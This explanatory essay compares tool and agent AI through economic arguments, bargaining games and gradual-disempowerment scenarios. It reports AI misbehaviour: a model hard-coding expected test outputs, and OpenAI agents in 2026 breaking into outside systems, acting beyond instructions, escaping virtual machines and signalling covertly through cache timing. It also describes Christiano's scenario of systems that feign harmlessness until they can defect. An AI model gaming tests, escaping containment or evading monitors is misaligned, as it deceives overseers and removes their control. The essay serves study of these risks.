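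Gwern expects companies to accept programs that are worse than people in several respects if they are much faster or cheaper. This can go badly, as it did in 2012, when a faulty program at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in under an hour. Gwern finds the loss unsurprising, because no profitable firm in that business could afford to have many people checking its trades.

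Human approval adds little delay when other steps in a decision take longer. In the supply negotiation, days pass between letters, so the purchasing manager's hour a week delays nothing. At 60 an hour, six months of her attention cost 1,560, or about 0.05% of a contract worth 3 million. A company that negotiates thousands of contracts worth 5,000 each could not give each one the same attention, which would cost almost a third of the contract's value. It could instead have its software refer only some cases to a person. If the software takes one minute and a reviewer takes ten, each decision takes 11 minutes when the reviewer checks every case, but an average of 1.5 minutes when the reviewer checks one in twenty.

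Competition will therefore tend to remove people first from decisions that are small, urgent and numerous. Software can make many of these, like the lending decisions, with very little agency. Gwern's economic argument explains why a company would replace `report` with `execute`, which is enough to make its software no longer a tool, but not why the company would also give the software broader goals or a longer list of actions.

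Companies sometimes have a reason to add goals to a program even when a person still makes the choice. Gwern mentions that YouTube moved from predicting the next video a viewer would watch to a form of reinforcement learning, which rewards the program for choosing videos that lead to whatever the company wants more of. Both programs display a list for the viewer to click, so they can take the same actions, but the second is more goal-directed.

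Tallinn's 2011 point about rival groups was a version of the economic argument. A system that produces a plan in one minute and then waits eight hours for approval is idle 99.8% of the time. In the emails, Karnofsky and Tallinn disagreed about whether there would be lasting rivals. Karnofsky thought the first group to switch on such a system could use it to develop superweapons and stop everyone else, and that a week's head start would be enough. In 2026, several companies in at least two countries are competing to build the most capable systems, which is closer to what Tallinn described.

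### Choosing what to learn from

Gwern's other argument, which would apply even if speed didn't matter, is that choosing one's own data reduces the number of examples needed. Suppose a chemist wants to know, to within about a degree, at what temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees a compound breaks down. If the test temperatures are picked at random, she needs roughly a thousand tests. If she can choose them, she starts at 500 degrees, moves to 750 if the compound survives or 250 if it doesn't, and keeps halving the range. Ten tests narrow it to about a degree, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Gwern cites theoretical results of this kind, in which the number of examples needed falls from about 1/ε to about log(1/ε), where ε is the acceptable error.

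He finds similar gains at every level of an AI system. A neural network answering a question can focus on the most relevant parts of the input and compute for longer when the question is hard. During training, a program can pick the most informative examples. Other programs can search for better network designs, and a system with access to the world can run experiments. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned to predict moves from records of human games. It then played against itself, explored positions not found in those records, and improved from professional to superhuman level.

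Records of human experts also lack the most catastrophic mistakes, because experts avoid them, so a system that learns only from these records can't learn what those mistakes lead to. Gwern concludes that a tool may be safe in the sense that it isn't an agent, but very unsafe because it is stupid outside routine use.

But Gwern uses "action" for very different things. When a network concentrates on one part of a photograph, nothing happens outside the computer, and a person can still take all the actions there. AlphaGo played against itself in a simulation whose rules its programmers knew completely, and the finished program can suggest moves to a human player. Only experiments and other actions in the outside world conflict with being a tool. Even the chemist's method doesn't need much agency, since the whole strategy is to test the midpoint, and she can run the tests herself.

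The argument is a bigger problem for LawZero than for Karnofsky. Karnofsky defined a tool by what it does with its results, so its makers could train it however they liked. LawZero's consequence invariance rules out rewards from users for helpful results, which are one of Gwern's sources of improvement. A scaffold could still recover some of the benefit by requesting informative experiments and saving the results for the next training run, but this would be slower than learning from each result immediately.

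### Is an agent always at least as good as a tool?

Gwern offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent can always match or exceed the best tool. An agent can behave like a tool by doing nothing except communicate. If T is the set of ways a tool could behave and A is the set of ways an agent could behave, then A contains T, and so for any measure of performance V,

the best V in A ≥ the best V in T.

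The inequality is correct, but it compares the best possible systems, and people have to use the ones that training produces. Gwern partly addresses this by assuming that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and a long enough horizon for the benefits of exploration to outweigh its losses.

The second assumption can easily fail. Suppose a system that advises a shop could also telephone customers, and there is a 30% chance that calls help. Finding out would take 50 trial calls at 4 each, for a total cost of 200. If calls do help, the shop gains 2 for each later customer, so the expected gain is 0.60 per customer. The trial is therefore worth its cost only if the shop has more than about 333 later customers.

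The proof also assumes that V measures what the principal wants. Suppose the flight-booking program scores flights by cost alone and books A because it is cheaper than B. If a third flight, C, is cheaper still but arrives the next day, the program will book C. Its score improves, but the passenger has to spend the night at the airport. Adding options never lowers the best available score, but it can leave the person worse off if the score omits something they care about.

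Some people also value a system's inability to act. A program without access to a hospital's drug pumps can't change a dose, even if its training went badly. An agent that has access but has learned to leave the pumps alone is equally safe only if it keeps doing so in situations its makers never tested. The hospital can verify that a program lacks access much more easily than it can verify how an agent will behave in those situations.

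### Where the computation goes

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, disputes the idea that agents will be more intelligent than tools. Writing when GPT-4 was new, he argued that training a model to predict fixed data is a very effective way to turn computing power into intelligence. A model that learns through trillions of small adjustments can't take an action and wait for the world to respond before each one. By his estimate, the resulting predictor accounts for 99.9% of the computation, and the further training and prompts that turn it into a chatbot or a trading agent are a small addition.

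Barak conceded most of the economic argument. He expected people to build agents that drive cars, write code and trade shares, and he did not claim that tools alone would bring the same economic benefits as agents or that a human must always be involved. He saw tools and agents as specialised for different work.

His estimate also implies that turning a predictor into an agent would be cheap. If the predictor cost 100 million to train, an adapter that accounts for a thousandth of the total would cost about 100,000. But the estimate is old, and AI companies have since put much more computing power into reinforcement learning. Prediction may still provide most of the knowledge in current models, though it is harder to claim that it provides nearly all of their intelligence.

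*Aren’t AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs tend to become more driven as companies train them to be more effective. One of its examples is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected values instead of solving the problem. This shows that training for results can produce behaviour that neither a model's makers nor its users wanted. It is weaker evidence that training produces a broad goal, because the behaviour was still aimed at passing the tests the model was given.

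### Decisions people gain by keeping

Gwern says that people want to be at their destination without driving, rather than to get good advice about a route. That is true of most commutes but not of every decision. The economist Daron Acemoglu argues in the Gulf Times for AI that advises people and leaves the decisions to them. He says that people learn by making decisions and thinking about the results, and that much of what they do is discovery rather than a search for the best option. He also fears that an industry focused on autonomous agents will automate more jobs and leave prosperity less widely shared.

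These are good reasons for people to keep making some decisions themselves, but they don't show that people will. A company that hands its purchasing to software gets the savings immediately, and it may be years before its staff notice the experience they have lost. The argument from learning works best for personal decisions, where the same person gets the benefits of delegating and loses the experience.

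Delegates can also do worse than the person would. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe a model by Liang in which an AI "clone" searches for a partner on someone's behalf among infinitely many other clones, but represents its owner slightly inaccurately. When enough different qualities matter in a match, this inaccuracy outweighs the advantage of the larger search, and the person does better by meeting just two people.

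Acemoglu's most important argument concerns bargaining. Most people lack the nerve to refuse every compromise, but a company could train a negotiator that never gives way. Suppose a buyer and a seller can gain 100 between them by agreeing on a price, and each can send a flexible negotiator or an uncompromising one:

| | Flexible seller | Uncompromising seller |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible buyer | 50 each | Buyer 20, seller 80 |
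| Uncompromising buyer | Buyer 80, seller 20 | No deal |

If the other side is flexible, it pays to be uncompromising. In the symmetric equilibrium of this game, each side is uncompromising 60% of the time, so 36% of negotiations fail and each side gains an average of 32. If both always sent flexible negotiators, each would gain 50. Hadfield and Koh warn that the freedom to choose an AI agent's preferences could lead to this kind of race to the bottom.

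An AI adviser might also recommend an uncompromising position, but Acemoglu points out that a human would then decide whether to take it. This protects the other side only if people do hesitate. If they routinely follow the adviser, the result will be the same as if an agent had acted for them.

### Rules that make delegation less attractive

In the bargaining example, each company has a reason to use an uncompromising agent, although both would do better if neither did. A rule that binds both would leave neither at a disadvantage. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but adds that the pressure to adopt them will always be there. His example is the US military, which had insisted it would never use fully autonomous drones. By 2019, according to Gwern, Pentagon papers had begun to discuss autonomous weapons that people could only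 audit afterwards.

Liability can change whether a company gains by dropping review. Suppose reviewing a decision costs $4, review prevents one error in every hundred decisions, and each error does $1,000 in damage. Review then prevents an average of $10 in damage per decision, so it is worth paying for. But if the company bears only 30% of the damage and its customers bear the rest, review saves the company just $3 per decision, and it will stop reviewing. If the law makes the company pay for all the damage, it will continue.

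This works less well for disasters. Suppose review costs 50 and removes a one-in-a-million chance of 1 billion in damage. The review is worth 1,000 per decision, but a company with assets of 20 million can't lose more than that, so the review is worth only 20 to the company. For decisions like this, the law would have to require either human approval in advance or enough insurance to cover the damage. Hadfield and Koh treat it as an open question which legal institutions would give AI agents good incentives.

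Existing rules can also encourage delegation to AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that employers who hire people face minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions, while AI systems face few equivalent costs. Some of the pressure to delegate therefore comes from laws that governments could change, for instance by taxing automated work more like human work.

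### OpenAI withdraws the internet

By 2026, companies were giving AI systems tasks that people could hardly supervise step by step. Genewein and colleagues mention one project that translated about 500,000 lines of code into another programming language in under two weeks. A reviewer who read 200 lines an hour would need 2,500 hours, or more than a year of full-time work, to read the result once. Automated tests can check much of it faster, but somebody has to decide whether passing them is good enough.

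OpenAI also took abilities away from its agents that year. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, a model training in what was supposed to be an isolated environment reached an outside chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI was also reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. In one, agents found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being told to, according to Condon (2026), *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

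OpenAI announced in late September that it had paused training of its latest models. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI announced the resumption on 23 October.

The one remaining restriction is on an agent's affordances, meaning the actions available to it. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without access to the live internet. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, the agents keep their browsers, computer-use tools and coding environments, but use them in a closed environment with a stored copy of web pages. They can communicate only with authorised agents. This reduces their affordances without making them less intelligent or less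 goal-directed.

This proved difficult. OpenAI had already cut many connections after the July incident, but had kept some for services such as logging and authentication. When it set other agents to look for weaknesses, they found ways to get limited internet access through almost all of these services. Some escaped from the virtual machines meant to contain them, and some found a way to signal to one another by manipulating a processor's memory cache and timing how long it took to load. OpenAI says it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially use without its monitors detecting it. But *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards,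 though the evaluators had not verified this.

The lending program has two possible actions because it can't discover a third. A highly capable agent's possible actions include any it can discover, and its makers may not know them all. There is therefore less reason to trust limited affordances to keep a sophisticated agent safe than a simple program, even though they matter most for sophisticated agents.

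The episode partly supports both sides of the argument about markets. OpenAI stopped work on its most valuable product for 11 days and said it expected to have to pause again. Its head and the head of its rival Anthropic had both called for a slowdown. But the pause was short, and the remaining restriction covers training, not the products that browse the web for customers. OpenAI intends to reconsider the restriction once better safeguards "justify broader internet access". President Trump said that the US would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and intended to stay ahead.

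### Losing influence through reasonable steps

The dependence form of the objection claims that people lose control by following advice, so it applies even if agents never replace tools. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes in two parts how this could happen to a whole society.

In the first part, machines become very good at achieving whatever people can measure quickly. It is easier to train a system to persuade someone than to help them find out what is true, because persuasion shows up at once in what they say or do. Police forces might reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints, and investors might surround themselves with advisers who manipulate them into believing that their money is doing good. People would notice some of these failures and choose better measures. Christiano fears that the system would eventually become too complicated for people to correct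 by reasoning.

The second part concerns systems that seek influence. While they are weak, they have a reason to look harmless and be useful, for example by making sensible policy recommendations so that more people consult them. They would stop cooperating only once society could no longer recover if many of them failed together.

Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose their influence even if no AI system tried to gain any. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on them. In the US, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI does most of the work, employers have less reason to keep workers content, and a government funded by taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters. Those companies can also use their growing wealth to influence the laws meant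 to restrain them.

Each step toward delegation may look sensible. Suppose a ministry hands software a tenth of its staff's remaining decisions every year, always choosing ones that software makes better than the staff do. After twenty years, the staff make only 12% of the decisions. By then, many of the officials who knew how to make the others will have retired, so taking those decisions back would be much harder than handing them over.

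#### Would people really end up worse off?

The economist Robin Hanson objected that Christiano's scenario depends on implausibly large *agency rents*, the extra gains an agent can extract because its principal can't monitor it perfectly. Christiano replied that the rents could be ordinary. People might become richer while their share of influence over the future shrank. If the economy doubles and people's share of it falls from 100% to 60%, they are 20% richer but control much less of what happens. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, and distinguish it from a worse case in which people can no longer afford basic necessities.

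*What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* agrees with Christiano on this point, because economists' models measure how much an agent can extract, not what it later does with the proceeds. But the essay finds little support for his scenario in those models either. They rarely include a principal less capable than the agent, and an extensive search found only two papers whose principal was less rational than the agent. Competition between AI systems might also limit how much they extract, since a principal could pick the one that took the least.

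Jedlička (2026) makes a different objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that strengthens the trend but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as protest, political conflict and people reinterpreting what is happening to them. New technology may make a change possible, but people decide whether to go ahead with it. The pressure that lawmakers and experts put on AI companies in 2026 is an example of what he thinks such scenarios omit.

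Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer "Not necessarily", because economic power can weaken the politics that would restrain it. Jedlička's criticism makes a smooth decline less likely, but it doesn't make a good outcome certain. He thinks fear of advanced AI could cause serious social conflict before the technology arrives. Neither side has the evidence to settle how strong the resistance will be compared with the pressure.

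#### Tools and other widely used AI

Margaryan (2025) argues in *AI is not an agent* that AI should remain a tool that people control and use for their own purposes, but warns that they may come to depend on tools and on the logic built into them.

The influence-seeking that Christiano describes is a problem for agents and for tools whose training rewards popularity. It is much less of a problem for a predictor whose training ignores the effects of its answers, because that training doesn't favour answers that lead people to consult it more.

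The first part of Christiano's argument also applies to honest tools. Suppose ten companies sell advisers based on honest predictors, and customers stay with whichever adviser leaves them feeling most certain. After a few years, the advisers still on sale will be the ones best at making people feel certain, even if no company ever trained for that. LawZero's rule stops a company from selecting its predictors by their effects, but it can't stop customers from doing so. He makes the general point that this kind of trial and error can happen across a whole economy as well as inside a computer.

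Tools can also cause the loss of bargaining power that worries Kulveit and colleagues. Suppose a government once needed 10,000 officials to handle evictions, and now needs only 200 to approve what software recommends. They may approve almost everything. But if the government orders something monstrous, those 200 people can refuse to sign, and the government will have to persuade or replace them. If the software carries out evictions itself, the government doesn't need their consent.
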